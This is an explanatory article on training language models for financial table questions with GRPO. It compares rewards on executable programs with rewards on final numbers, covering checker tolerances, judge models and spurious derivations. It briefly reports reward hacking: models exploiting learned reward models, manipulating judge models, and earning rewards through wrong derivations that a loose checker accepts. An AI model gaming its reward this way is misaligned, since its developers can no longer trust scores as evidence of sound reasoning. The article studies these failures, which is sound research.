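# Executable programs versus final numbers as training rewards for financial table reasoning

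## Financial table questions, answer programs and training rewards

Financial table question answering is the task of using a page from a company's financial report to answer a plain-language question, such as how fast revenue grew. The page contains text and a table, and the answer is usually a number that does not appear on the page, so answering requires finding the right figures and calculating with them. Researchers train language models for this partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The rule may grade only the final number. Alternatively, the model writes its calculation as a small program, a computer runs it, and the rule grades either the result or the program itself.

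### A question and its program

The simplest questions take one step of arithmetic. Le, Ha and colleagues give an example in *VLSP 2025 challenge* about a Vietnamese property developer whose table lists net revenue of 391 billion dong for 2022 and 914 billion for 2023. The question asks for 2023 revenue as a multiple of 2022 revenue. The correct program is `divide(914, 391)`, which gives 2.338. The arithmetic is easy, so someone who gets this wrong has probably used the wrong row (gross profit, at 163 and 513, is just below), divided the wrong way round, or read the question as asking for a growth rate.

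That item comes from ViNumQA, a Vietnamese dataset that follows the format of FinQA, an English dataset from 2021. Each FinQA item contains one page of a company's report, with its text and single table, and a question about the page. It also contains the supporting facts, which are the sentences and table rows needed to answer the question. Finally, it includes a gold program and a gold answer, which are the calculation and result that the dataset's annotators recorded as correct.

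One FinQA question asks for the growth rate of Entergy Louisiana's net revenue in 2008. The table lists net revenue of $991.1 million for 2007, four causes of change, and net revenue of $959.2 million for 2008. The gold program is `subtract(959.2, 991.1), divide(#0, 991.1)`, where `#0` is the result of the first step. The program's result is −0.03219, which the annotator also wrote as −3.2%. The operands, or inputs to the operations, are two figures from the table and the result of the first step.

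Gold annotations can contain errors. A question on Citigroup's 2010 report asks for the growth of a class of loans whose fair value went from 1.6 to 2.5 billion dollars. The annotator's written answer, 56.25%, is correct for those numbers. But the gold program divides in its first step instead of subtracting, so it returns 0.97656. The dataset stores both values, and a model that answers 56.25% is marked correct only if the developer compares its answer with the written one.

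### How FinQA came about

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) built *FINQA* from the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies between 1999 and 2019. They kept pages with no more than one table and excluded tables with over 20 rows or complicated nested layouts, which left 12,719 pages. After early trials on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, went badly, they hired eleven finance professionals in the United States, including accountants and MBAs, and paid them about two dollars a question. The experts could write up to two questions for each page or skip it. For each question, they wrote a program of at most five steps using ten available operations, and marked the supporting facts. In eight weeks, they produced 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages, with 6,251 questions for training, 883 for validation and 1,147 for testing. No report appears in more than one of these sets.

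To check the quality, the team had two outside professionals answer 200 of the questions. Their programs gave the gold answer 91.16% of the time on average, compared with 50.68% for Mechanical Turk workers. The professionals' score is a rough ceiling for models, so a model that disagrees with the gold answer on a few questions in a hundred may not be wrong on those questions.

Most calculations in FinQA are short, with 59.10% of the programs taking one step, 32.71% two, and 8.19% three or more. Division makes up 45.29% of all operations, because financial analysis uses so many ratios, and subtraction makes up another 28.20%. In both, swapping the operands changes the answer. The table alone is enough for 62.43% of the questions and the text alone for 23.42%, while 14.15% need both. Reasoning in FinQA is therefore largely a matter of choosing the right row, year and denominator. If a one-step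 program is wrong, the error is in the operation or an operand.

Chen and colleagues also had a practical reason to ask models for programs. A model that generated the number directly got 0.30% of the test questions right, while their best program-writing model got 61.24%. The program-writing model did better because an interpreter did its arithmetic. Both were small models from 2021 that could barely do arithmetic themselves, and neither was trained with a reward.

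Two related datasets also appear in this literature. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions on 2,757 combinations of table and text from 182 financial reports. It gives a derivation for each calculated answer and, where needed, the answer's scale (thousands, millions, percent). *CONVFINQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits FinQA's programs into single steps and rejoins some of them. Experts then wrote the results as 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions, in which a later question may depend on an earlier one.

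### Rewards that a rule can check

The obvious use for a gold program is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is given the page and the question and trained to reproduce what the expert wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts and learns from their scores. For chat assistants, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Where a question has a known answer, a checking function can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this practice "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its training maximizes the value the checking function returns for an answer, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model.

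*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, applied such a simple signal to a base model. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the proper markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately kept learned reward models out of this stage because it had observed that models tend to learn to exploit the reward models' mistakes during large-scale training, a failure called reward hacking.

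### GRPO step by step

That experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO trains an extra network to estimate how well an attempt should do, then compares the actual reward with that estimate. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

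For each question, the current model samples a group of $G$ answers ($G$ was 16 for *DeepSeek-R1*). The reward rule scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. From each reward one subtracts the group's mean, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update then changes the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Two mechanisms limit this change. An answer earns no further credit once its probability has moved more than a set amount from its value when the answer was sampled, and a penalty grows as the model departs from a reference copy of itself.

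Suppose a model samples four programs for the Vietnamese revenue question, and each program earns a reward of 1 if its result is 2.338 and 0 otherwise. If only one program returns 2.338, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Program | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `divide(914, 391)` | 2.338 | 1 | +1.73 |
| `divide(391, 914)` | 0.428 | 0 | −0.58 |
| `subtract(914, 391), divide(#0, 391)` | 1.338 | 0 | −0.58 |
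| `divide(513, 163)` | 3.147 | 0 | −0.58 |

The formula simplifies when the reward is always 0 or 1. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each right answer has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.87. If 15 are right, each of them has an advantage of only 0.26, and the wrong one has −3.87. If all 16 get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

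*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because the divisor is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions two later variants, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, and DAPO, which filters out questions on which no attempt succeeds. It criticizes the whole family of methods because the training signal still comes mainly from the final outcome.

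Two features of the method matter more for table questions than the choice of variant. When there is one reward per answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a sound first step and a confused remark after it more likely or less likely together. The formula also uses nothing about an answer except its reward. If a fifth program had reached 2.338 by a foolish route, training would have made that route more likely too, by exactly as much as `divide(914, 391)`. GRPO has no separate way to catch this, so any protection has to come from the reward rule.

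### Outcomes and steps

An outcome reward gives the whole attempt one score based on its final result, while a step reward, or process reward, scores the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff between them. Outcome rewards are hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy, but they don't directly show which steps helped. Step rewards give more information about the steps, but they generally come from a learned model, which can be biased and can be exploited during training.

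In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on final answers with training on solution steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One model learned from its own solutions, keeping those that reached the right number. This is an outcome reward, though the training method was simpler than GRPO. Another model learned by imitating human-written solutions, which the researchers count as supervision of steps. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. But when people checked the solutions with correct final answers, they found faulty reasoning in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's.

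Those last two percentages are noisy. Each model's figure comes from 200 problems, and the ranges overlap after allowing for disagreement between raters. Another result suggests that outcome rewards don't always lead to worse reasoning. When the model first imitated human solutions and then trained on final-answer correctness, its final-answer errors fell to 20.2% while its reasoning errors stayed about the same, at 12.1%. The starting point seems to have mattered a good deal. The lowest rate of reasoning errors, 3.4%, came from starting with imitation and then adding a learned reward model, both for training and for choosing among 96 sampled solutions. That reward model had learned only from whether final answers were right. A reward model that had learned from human labels on each step, used in the same two ways, gave 3.8%, which is no real difference given the noise.

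More surprisingly, Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels they were trained on. Apparently the easiest way to predict whether a solution is correct is to check whether its steps make sense. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on the same idea. A model writes out its reasoning about a solution and predicts whether the outcome is correct. It is rewarded only for the prediction, but its checking of individual steps also improves. The argument for why this should work requires that the validity of the steps determine the outcome.

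In table questions that condition can fail, because a wrong derivation can produce the right number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls these false positives the main weakness of checking final answers. In its experiments on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, reward models trained on step labels were clearly better at picking the best of 500 solutions than those trained on outcomes. The paper also says that MATH may exaggerate the false-positive problem. Whether the problem is better or worse in financial tables has to be tested. Results from multi-step mathematics may not carry over, because 59.10% of FinQA's programs have only one step.

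A program falls between the two kinds of reward because it records steps but can also be run by a computer. Its operands can be compared with the table, so scoring the steps need not involve a learned judge. *MERIT* (2026), which applies GRPO to questions about pictures of tables, takes a partly similar approach without programs. It gives separate rewards for the table cells that the model cites as evidence, the calculation, the final answer and the format. The evidence reward is an F1 score, which is high only if most of the cited cells are correct and most of the correct cells are cited. This requires someone to have recorded the correct cells beforehand.

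The revenue example gives one reason to doubt that rewarding a calculation a computer can run teaches sounder reasoning than rewarding the number. Running `divide(914, 391)` and comparing the result with 2.338 is still an outcome reward, because the comparison uses only the final number. It does exclude arithmetic slips and answers with no calculation behind them, unless the model writes 2.338 into its program as a constant. Checking that 914 and 391 are the net revenue figures for the right years is a separate test, which a developer may or may not add. A model trained with programs could improve because of the running, the checking, or something unrelated to either.

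## Rewarding only the final number

A final-number reward compares the number a model states with the gold answer and ignores everything else the model wrote. The model can reason in prose, set out a calculation or give no reasoning at all. If $o$ is the model's output and $a^*$ is the gold answer, the reward is

$$R(o, a^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{match}\big(\mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{extract}(o)),\ \mathrm{norm}(a^*)\big) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

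The rule extracts a number from the output, converts it and the reference answer to a common form, and compares them. Each step requires decisions, and a bad one can cause a false reject, which withholds the reward from a correct derivation, or a false accept, which rewards an incorrect one.

### Finding the number and reading it

XTuner, an open-source library for training language models, extracts answers to GSM8K word problems in two ways. Its strict mode takes the last number that follows four hash signs and removes the commas. Its flexible mode takes the last number anywhere in the text. Both would make mistakes on financial answers. Flexible mode extracts 2023 from "revenue grew 14% in 2023". Strict mode's pattern allows only a minus sign, digits, commas and periods, so it finds nothing if the hash signs are followed directly by a dollar sign or by (31.9), which is how accountants write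 −31.9.

Developers of financial systems usually tell the model to put its answer in a fixed wrapper, such as a pair of tags or LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. A response without the wrapper may receive no reward even if its number is right, so some developers add a separate format reward to teach the model to use it.

Removing commas and converting bracketed negatives is safe, but percentages are harder to handle. Suppose revenue rises from $50 million to $57 million, and the dataset stores the growth rate as 0.14. Here is how three plausible rules treat four answers.

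| Model's answer | Delete the percent sign | Divide by 100 if there is a percent sign | Divide by 100, then forgive a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | accept | accept | accept |
| 14% | reject | accept | accept |
| 14 | reject | reject | accept |
| 0.14% | accept | reject | accept |

The first rule rejects the most natural answer, 14%, and accepts 0.14%, which is a hundred times too small. The second handles both correctly but rejects a bare 14, which is a reasonable reply to "by what percentage did revenue grow?" The third accepts the bare 14 but also accepts 0.14%. Better text handling can't fully solve this, because whether 14 is right depends on the question.

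Scale and sign cause the same trouble. If a table is headed "in millions", a model might answer 914 or 914,000,000. If asked how far revenue fell, it may answer 31.9 when the gold answer is −31.9. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) report in *FinanceReasoning* that the scoring for an earlier benchmark, FinanceMath, disregards units and signs. That avoids these false rejects, but a 14% rise then matches a 14% fall. Tang and colleagues instead specified the units, percentage format, sign and number of decimal places they expected, which makes answers less ambiguous to check.

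### Exact match or a tolerance

The strictest comparison is exact match. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Table-R1*, used it to train models on short-answer questions, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Exact match can reject correct answers because of rounding. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, give the examples of 13.12% for a gold answer of 13.1% and 46.18 billion for a gold answer of 46184055450.1. In the same units, the first pair differs by about 0.15% and the second by about 0.009%.

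A tolerance accepts any answer close enough to the gold answer. Tang and colleagues report that BizBench, an earlier financial benchmark, allows a 1% error, and they tightened this to 0.2% for their own benchmark. In the Entergy question, for example, the gold program gives −0.03219. The last column uses a rule that accepts an answer within 1% or within 0.01 in absolute terms.

| Model's answer | How the model got it | Error | Within 0.001% | Within 0.2% | Within 1% | Within 1% or 0.01 |
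|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.22% | correctly, two decimals | 0.04% | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| −3.2% | correctly, one decimal | 0.58% | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| −3.33% | divided by 2008 revenue instead of 2007 | 3.5% | reject | reject | reject | accept |

The annotator's written answer, −3.2%, would fail a 0.2% tolerance when checked against the result of the annotator's own program. So a strict tolerance suits a model that outputs many digits, or a question that specifies the rounding.

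The rule in the last column comes from a training environment built by the data company Snorkel AI. According to Hugging Face's *FinQA Environment*, the checker reads the number from a box, handles percentages, fractions and decimals, and returns 1 if the answer is within 1% or 0.01 of the gold answer. The absolute limit is looser for any gold answer smaller than 1, so if growth rates are stored as fractions, an answer can be off by a whole percentage point and still earn the reward.

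This rule can reward a model that calculates growth by dividing by the wrong year's figure. If the true growth rate is $g$, dividing by the later year's figure gives $g/(1+g)$, which differs from the right answer by $g^2/(1+g)$. That difference is less than 0.01 for any rise of up to about 10.5% and any fall of up to about 9.5%. A large company's revenue often changes by less than that in a year, so the rule would reward a model that always makes this mistake on those questions. With the 1% limit alone, the mistake is accepted only when the change is about 1% or less.

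### How many wrong calculations match by chance

A wide tolerance also accepts results from calculations unrelated to the question. For example, twenty numbers on a page make 190 pairs, and each pair gives one sum, one product, two differences and two ratios, for a total of 1,140 one-step calculations. If the results are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, each power of ten contains 380 of them. A tolerance of 1% either way covers $\log_{10}(1.01/0.99) \approx 0.0087$ of a power of ten, so about 3.3 of the calculations would match a given answer by chance.

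| Tolerance either way | Expected chance matches, one step | Expected chance matches, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | about 400 |
| 0.2% | 0.66 | about 80 |
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 0.4 |

In the two-step column, a second operation can combine the first result with any number on the page. This allows up to 136,800 calculations, though some repeat others in a different order.

These figures are illustrative. Results from a real table cluster together, many differences are negative, and a model doesn't pick operations at random. Its mistakes are more likely to look sensible, like the wrong denominator above, and often give a result near the right one. Still, the illustration shows how much the tolerance matters. At 1%, a model that tries many calculations could expect some unrelated one-step calculation to earn the reward on a typical question, compared with about one question in 300 at 0.001%.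 Tightening the tolerance doesn't help when a wrong derivation gives exactly the gold answer, which the next section covers.

### Asking a judge model

The other way to deal with formats is to have a second language model check whether two answers agree. Liu and colleagues did this for Fin-R1, a financial model with 7 billion parameters. They passed the text between the answer tags to a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, which judged whether it meant the same as the gold answer. An attempt earned 1 point for a match and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the proper tags. Under GRPO, the point for tags stops affecting training on a question once every attempt earns it, because it raises each attempt's score and the group's average by the same amount.

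In *Fin-o1*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge. They also dropped exact match when scoring their finished models, because differences in percentages, rounding and number format made correct answers look wrong.

A judge can read "46.18 billion" without a hand-written rule, but it also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured 99.6% accuracy for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge they used to filter training data. A different model gave the rewards, and the judge they measured was marking answers from a model that had not been trained to score well with it. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes in setup, such as the order of options or the placement of instructions, can move judge-based scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They add that models can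 manipulate judges, and they recommend a programmed check wherever one exists.

A rule-based checker is usually enough for financial numbers. Snorkel AI's *Building FinQA* (2026) explains that its checker converts LaTeX, percentages, fractions, thousands separators and bracketed negatives before comparing answers, which makes a judge unnecessary and training faster and cheaper. Writing such a checker takes some care. bhavishya-pohani (2026), who submitted the environment's code, listed 49 passing tests for answer matching alone and had to fix how the code handled answers with more than one value.

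### Two other projects called FinQA

Snorkel AI's environment has the same name as the 2021 dataset but uses different data. Its 290 questions cover 22 companies and are based on the annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. The model has to find the right table itself. It can make at most 50 tool calls to list a company's tables, inspect them and query them in SQL, a database language, before it submits a number. One question asks for the ratio of Alphabet's domestic to foreign income in 2022. The answer is 6.118, and the environment accepts anything within 1% of that, from about 6.06 to 6.18. Hugging Face's documentation marks the questions as for evaluation only, so they serve as a test set even though the environment has a reward rule.

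The training data came from rLLM, an open-source reinforcement learning project at the University of California, Berkeley, which worked with Snorkel AI. Its FinQA dataset has 5,110 question-answer pairs, 4,030 of them for training, and covers 207 companies and 6,923 tables. rLLM used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters on the training pairs. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers, and the developers stored its verdicts for reuse to save money. The Hugging Face model card for a related training run lists the same judge plus a small bonus for inspecting the correct tables, so that run's reward did not depend only on the final number.

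### What training with this reward achieved

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after reinforcement learning. For models that first learned by imitating written solutions, the "before" score was measured after that imitation stage.

| Model trained | Reward comparison | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1, without imitation | judge, plus format | FinQA (2021) | 60.0 | 62.1 |
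| Fin-R1, after imitation | judge, plus format | FinQA (2021) | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| Fin-o1 (PPO), after imitation | judge | FinQA (2021) | 71.78 | 72.05 |
| Table-R1 from Qwen2.5-7B | exact match, plus format | FinQA (2021) | 66.4 | 70.8 |
| Table-R1 from Llama-3.1-8B | exact match, plus format | FinQA (2021) | 57.1 | 62.3 |
| rLLM's agent | judge | Snorkel AI's benchmark | 27.9 | 59.7 |

On FinQA, the 2021 dataset, the reward's gains are modest, and imitation accounts for most of Fin-R1's improvement. Liu and colleagues first had the large model DeepSeek-R1 write solutions, kept the good ones and trained the small model to reproduce them, which raised its score from 60.0 to 73.0. The reward then added three points. This gain is suggestive at best, because they tested on at most 1,000 FinQA questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. The reward on its own helped more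 on ConvFinQA, raising the score from 66.0 to 76.3, but it lowered the score on another financial test, Ant_Finance, from 85.0 to 72.2.

Liu and colleagues also found that the model trained only with the reward often wrote incoherently, and they attribute this to the reward not assessing the reasoning. Their example asks for the price-earnings ratio of a company with a profit of 2 million yuan, 500,000 shares and a share price of 40 yuan. The right answer is 10. The model produced loosely connected words, including "apple banana", and answered 4. That answer is wrong, so the example doesn't show incoherent text earning the accuracy reward. On the same question, the model trained only by imitation correctly worked out 10 step by step but then stated the answer as 100, a mistake that a final-number reward does penalise.

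Fin-o1's PPO run is the cleanest test of rewarding a judge's verdict on the answer, because it used no other reward. It gained 0.27 points, or about three questions out of 1,100. Qian and colleagues' GRPO run scored slightly higher, at 73.03, but it also rewarded sound logic, correct format and right answers to questions with very long contexts. Either the algorithm or the extra rewards could explain the gap of about eleven questions between the two runs.

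Yang and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because their models gained four to five points on FinQA without seeing it in training. The models learned from general table questions, fact checking and free-form answers. They scored slightly higher, at 71.7 and 64.3, when trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions instead. For the final scores, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini re-mark every answer that failed exact match. This corrects false rejects but not false accepts, so it can only raise a score. They re-marked the untrained models' answers in the same way, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

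The largest gain by far is rLLM's. Hugging Face's model card, *rLLM FinQA 4B*, reports that the agent also improved from 13.9% to 26.6% on a harder set of reasoning questions. The judge, GPT-5-nano, scores 50.0% on Snorkel AI's benchmark, nearly ten points below the model it helped to train. It could still serve as the judge because checking an answer against a known one is much easier than finding it. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) attributes the improvement to reliable tool use, since untrained models invent column names and write queries that return nonsense. A reward on the final number can teach reliable tool use because a failed query usually leads to a wrong number. If that explains the improvement, much of the gain may have little to do with financial calculation.

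Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, even on the same test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, Qian and colleagues report 55.37% on FinQA, Liu and colleagues report 60.0%, and Yang and colleagues report 66.4%. Fin-R1's developers report 76.0% for their model, but Qian and colleagues report 58.74%. The papers use different prompts, question samples and scoring methods, and together these differences change the score by more than any training gain on FinQA in the table.

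This reward also gives a model no reason to leave a question blank, since a wrong number and a blank both earn zero. On factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was about the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A version trained only to imitate written reasoning left 76 unanswered, so training without this reward can also make a model less likely to abstain.

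### When the gold answer is wrong

A final-number reward is based only on the gold answer, and a fair number of gold answers are wrong. Tang and colleagues rechecked 1,330 questions from four public datasets and revised 15.6% of them. They corrected the answer in 95 cases, or 7.1%, and rewrote an unclear question in the other 113. For example, "the range of" could mean either the interval 70.18–81.05 or the difference, 10.87. In CodeFinQA, a version of FinQA with Python solutions, they corrected 55 of 795 answers and clarified 58 questions.

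They then rescored two DeepSeek models. On the original CodeFinQA with the looser tolerance, DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.88% and the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.76%. On the revised version with the stricter tolerance, their scores rose to 87.42% and 85.41%, reversing their order. The revisions affected only 14.2% of the questions, so they can't explain all of DeepSeek-R1's 26.5-point gain. Much of the rest probably came from specifying the expected units and format. If so, formatting caused false rejects that accounted for at least 12 points of DeepSeek-R1's apparent errors, more than wrong gold answers could have caused.

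If the gold answer is wrong, correct attempts earn no reward in training, and an attempt that repeats the annotator's mistake earns the full reward. This would happen with the Citigroup question if a developer used the faulty program's result as the gold answer. A reader can find that mistake by looking at the program, but rLLM's data has only a question and a number, so someone would have to work out the answer again to find one.

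### Why developers use it anyway

The final-number reward is quick to compute. A programmed comparison takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to write an answer, and even a judge only has to read a short answer. This speed matters because GRPO needs a score for several attempts at every question.

Rewarding only the final number also requires no gold program. FinQA's creators had to hire finance professionals to write theirs, whereas Yang and colleagues could use 20,499 existing table questions annotated with only short answers. Liu and colleagues left questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong out of their imitation stage because there was no good solution to copy, but they could include those questions in the reward stage, which needed only the final answer.

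Finally, the reward accepts any valid method. On the Entergy question, instead of following the gold program, a model could divide 959.2 by 991.1 and subtract 1, or add up the four listed causes of change and divide the total by 991.1. Both methods are right and earn the reward, and nobody has to list the acceptable derivations in advance.

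## Right numbers from wrong derivations

A spurious derivation gives the gold answer for a particular table but doesn't compute the requested quantity. Chen and colleagues include a clear example among the errors of their best FinQA model.

### The shares that stayed at $42

The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares, which are shares granted to employees but not yet earned.

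| Date | Non-vested shares | Average fair value per share |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2009 | 762 | $42 |
| May 31, 2010 | 713 | $42 |

The gold program calculates the total value at each date and then the percentage change: `multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)`. The totals are 32,004 and 29,946, a change of −6.43%. The model wrote `subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)`, which calculates the percentage change in the number of shares and also gives −6.43%.

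The two results agree to the last decimal place because the price cancels. Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the share counts and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the prices. The question asks for

$$\frac{q_2 p_2 - q_1 p_1}{q_1 p_1} = \frac{q_2}{q_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_1} - 1$$

and the model's program computes $q_2/q_1 - 1$. These are equal only if the price stays the same.

If the 2010 price had been $45, the total value would have risen from 32,004 to 32,085. The right answer would then be +0.25%, but the model's program would still return −6.43%.

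An analyst who noticed that both prices were $42 could sensibly skip the multiplication. The model may also have skipped it because the prices were equal, but its program never refers to the price, so nobody can tell. It is safer to apply the word "spurious" to the derivation as written, without guessing how the model produced it.

### What does not count as spurious

The same question shows how a spurious derivation differs from other things that can produce a right answer.

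| Model's response | Result on the real table | Result with a 2010 price of $45 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of shares | −6.43% | −6.43% | spurious |
| 2010 total divided by 2009 total, minus 1 | −6.43% | +0.25% | valid alternative |
| "−6.43%" and nothing else | −6.43% | no calculation to repeat | lucky guess or memory |
| Gold program, described as "growth in share count" | −6.43% | +0.25% | right calculation, badly explained |

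A valid alternative differs from the gold program but still gives the right answer when the figures change. Sometimes it relies on a rule of accounting. For example, adding up the four causes of change in Entergy's revenue is valid because the causes in such a table always add up to the total change.

When a model guesses the right number, no derivation leads to it, though the model may write text that looks like one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from the AIME mathematics competition. Asked about distances inside a tetrahedron, a model set up some incorrect formulas, never evaluated them, wrote that it had calculated the values, and gave the correct answer, 104. The model may have guessed it or remembered it from a web page in its training data.

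Bad explanations are harder to distinguish from bad derivations, particularly when the model reasons in prose. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes instructions for a judge model to find flawed reasoning behind right answers. The judge is supposed to assess the validity of the reasoning and not the writing style, but the instructions also list skipped steps as a flaw, so a model that correctly answers a simple question in one line could fail. Tu and colleagues also warn that written reasoning need not match the model's internal computation. When a computer runs a program, the result does come from the written steps.

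### Where the coincidences come from

Wrong derivations can match the gold answer for a few reasons besides a loose tolerance that lets near misses through. Two of the examples below use the share table, and the other three are invented.

| Source of the coincidence | Question | Right calculation | Spurious calculation | Both give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cells | Total value of the shares in 2010 | 713 × the 2010 price | 713 × the 2009 price | 29,946 |
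| Cancelling factor | Change in the total value | change in shares × price | change in shares | −6.43% |
| Printed total | Debt due within two years | 300 + 200 | copy "total debt", when no debt is due later | 500 |
| Yes/no question | Did revenue rise? | compare revenue in the two years | compare profit in the two years | no |
| Errors that cancel | This year's salaries plus rent | 110 + 100 | last year's 120 + 90 | 210 |

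Mistakes are hardest to detect when two table cells hold the same value, because even someone reading the program may not see them. FinQA's programs usually give an operand's value but not its position in the table. If a model takes the 2009 price by mistake and that price equals the correct one, it still writes the correct program, `multiply(713, 42)`.

When two cells in a table hold the same value, the final number can also hide a mistake that is visible in the program. One FinQA question asks what Kellogg's 2014 profit would be if it grew at the same pace as in 2013. The right method divides the 2013 profit, 2,098, by the 2012 profit, 2,014, and multiplies the result by 2,098 to get about 2,185.5. The model divided 2,098 by itself and so wrongly predicted no growth, but the same program would have been marked correct if profit had been flat in 2013.

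Cancelling factors matter in finance because so many questions ask for ratios. If both figures are in millions, a model can always ignore the millions when it divides one by the other. A share price or an exchange rate cancels only if it hasn't changed between the two figures.

Copying a printed total is a valid method if the total covers exactly the items in the question, but it is spurious if the total also covers other items that happen to be zero.

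A model that makes the wrong comparison still has roughly an even chance of answering a yes/no question correctly. FinQA has few such questions. Only its `greater` operation returns true or false, and the four basic arithmetic operations make up 94.29% of all operations. Yes/no questions can be a serious problem in other datasets. In one true-or-false test in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), about 96% of the flawed outputs from Gemma, one of Google's open models, combined a correct verdict with incorrect reasoning. Models sometimes gave the verdict before the reasoning.

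Wen and colleagues print another AIME answer in which errors cancel. The problem is to count certain colorings of an octagon's corners. For colorings with two, three and four blue corners, the model counted 20, 40 and 46, but the correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. The errors of −8, −16 and +24 sum to zero, so the total was right. Such a neat cancellation is suspicious, and the model may have been working towards a memorized answer.

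### Spurious programs in semantic parsing

Researchers studied this problem well before large language models were trained with GRPO. In semantic parsing, a system translates a question into a small program and runs it on a table or database. Expert-written programs are expensive, so many researchers trained their systems on questions and answers alone. The system searched for programs that gave the right answer and learned from whatever it found, much as a model does when it is rewarded for its program's result.

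In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) counted such programs for WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. One table lists an athlete's results.

| Year | Finishing place | Time in seconds | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 | 47.12 | Hungary |
| 2003 | 1 | 46.69 | Finland |
| 2005 | 11 | 46.62 | Germany |
| 2007 | 1 | 182.05 | Thailand |
| 2008 | 7 | 180.32 | China |

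The question is where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. A correct program selects the rows with a first place and returns the venue of the last one. Spurious programs return the same answer. One returns the venue from the row with the longest time. Another subtracts one from the year in the last row and returns the venue for 2007.

Across 14,152 questions, Pasupat and Liang's system found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that produced the right answer. On 252 questions for which they had written a correct program by hand, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it. The ratio of these averages suggests that about 88% of the programs that produced the right answer were spurious. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different sets of questions and the number of correct programs varied enormously. The paper's best-known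 figure, 92.1%, is instead the share of spurious programs that they could rule out by changing the tables.

Counting 3,000 correct programs also understates the problem, because they all express the same calculation. When Pasupat and Liang grouped programs that behaved alike, they got an average of 1,237 groups per question, and at most one of those groups should be correct if the question is unambiguous.

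*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar excess in a different task, where a program carries out instructions such as moving a man in a yellow hat. It reports an average of at least 1,600 answer-matching programs per example, almost all of them spurious. In one example, the man in the yellow hat also wears a red shirt. A program that moves the person in the red shirt gets the right result, but a system trained on it learns that "yellow hat" means "red shirt".

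Guu and colleagues give two reasons why training reinforced such programs. The first is that the system mostly tries programs to which it already assigns a high probability, and before training it assigns much higher probabilities to short programs than to long ones. Short spurious programs therefore turn up early and earn rewards, which makes the system try them even more, and it may never try the correct program.

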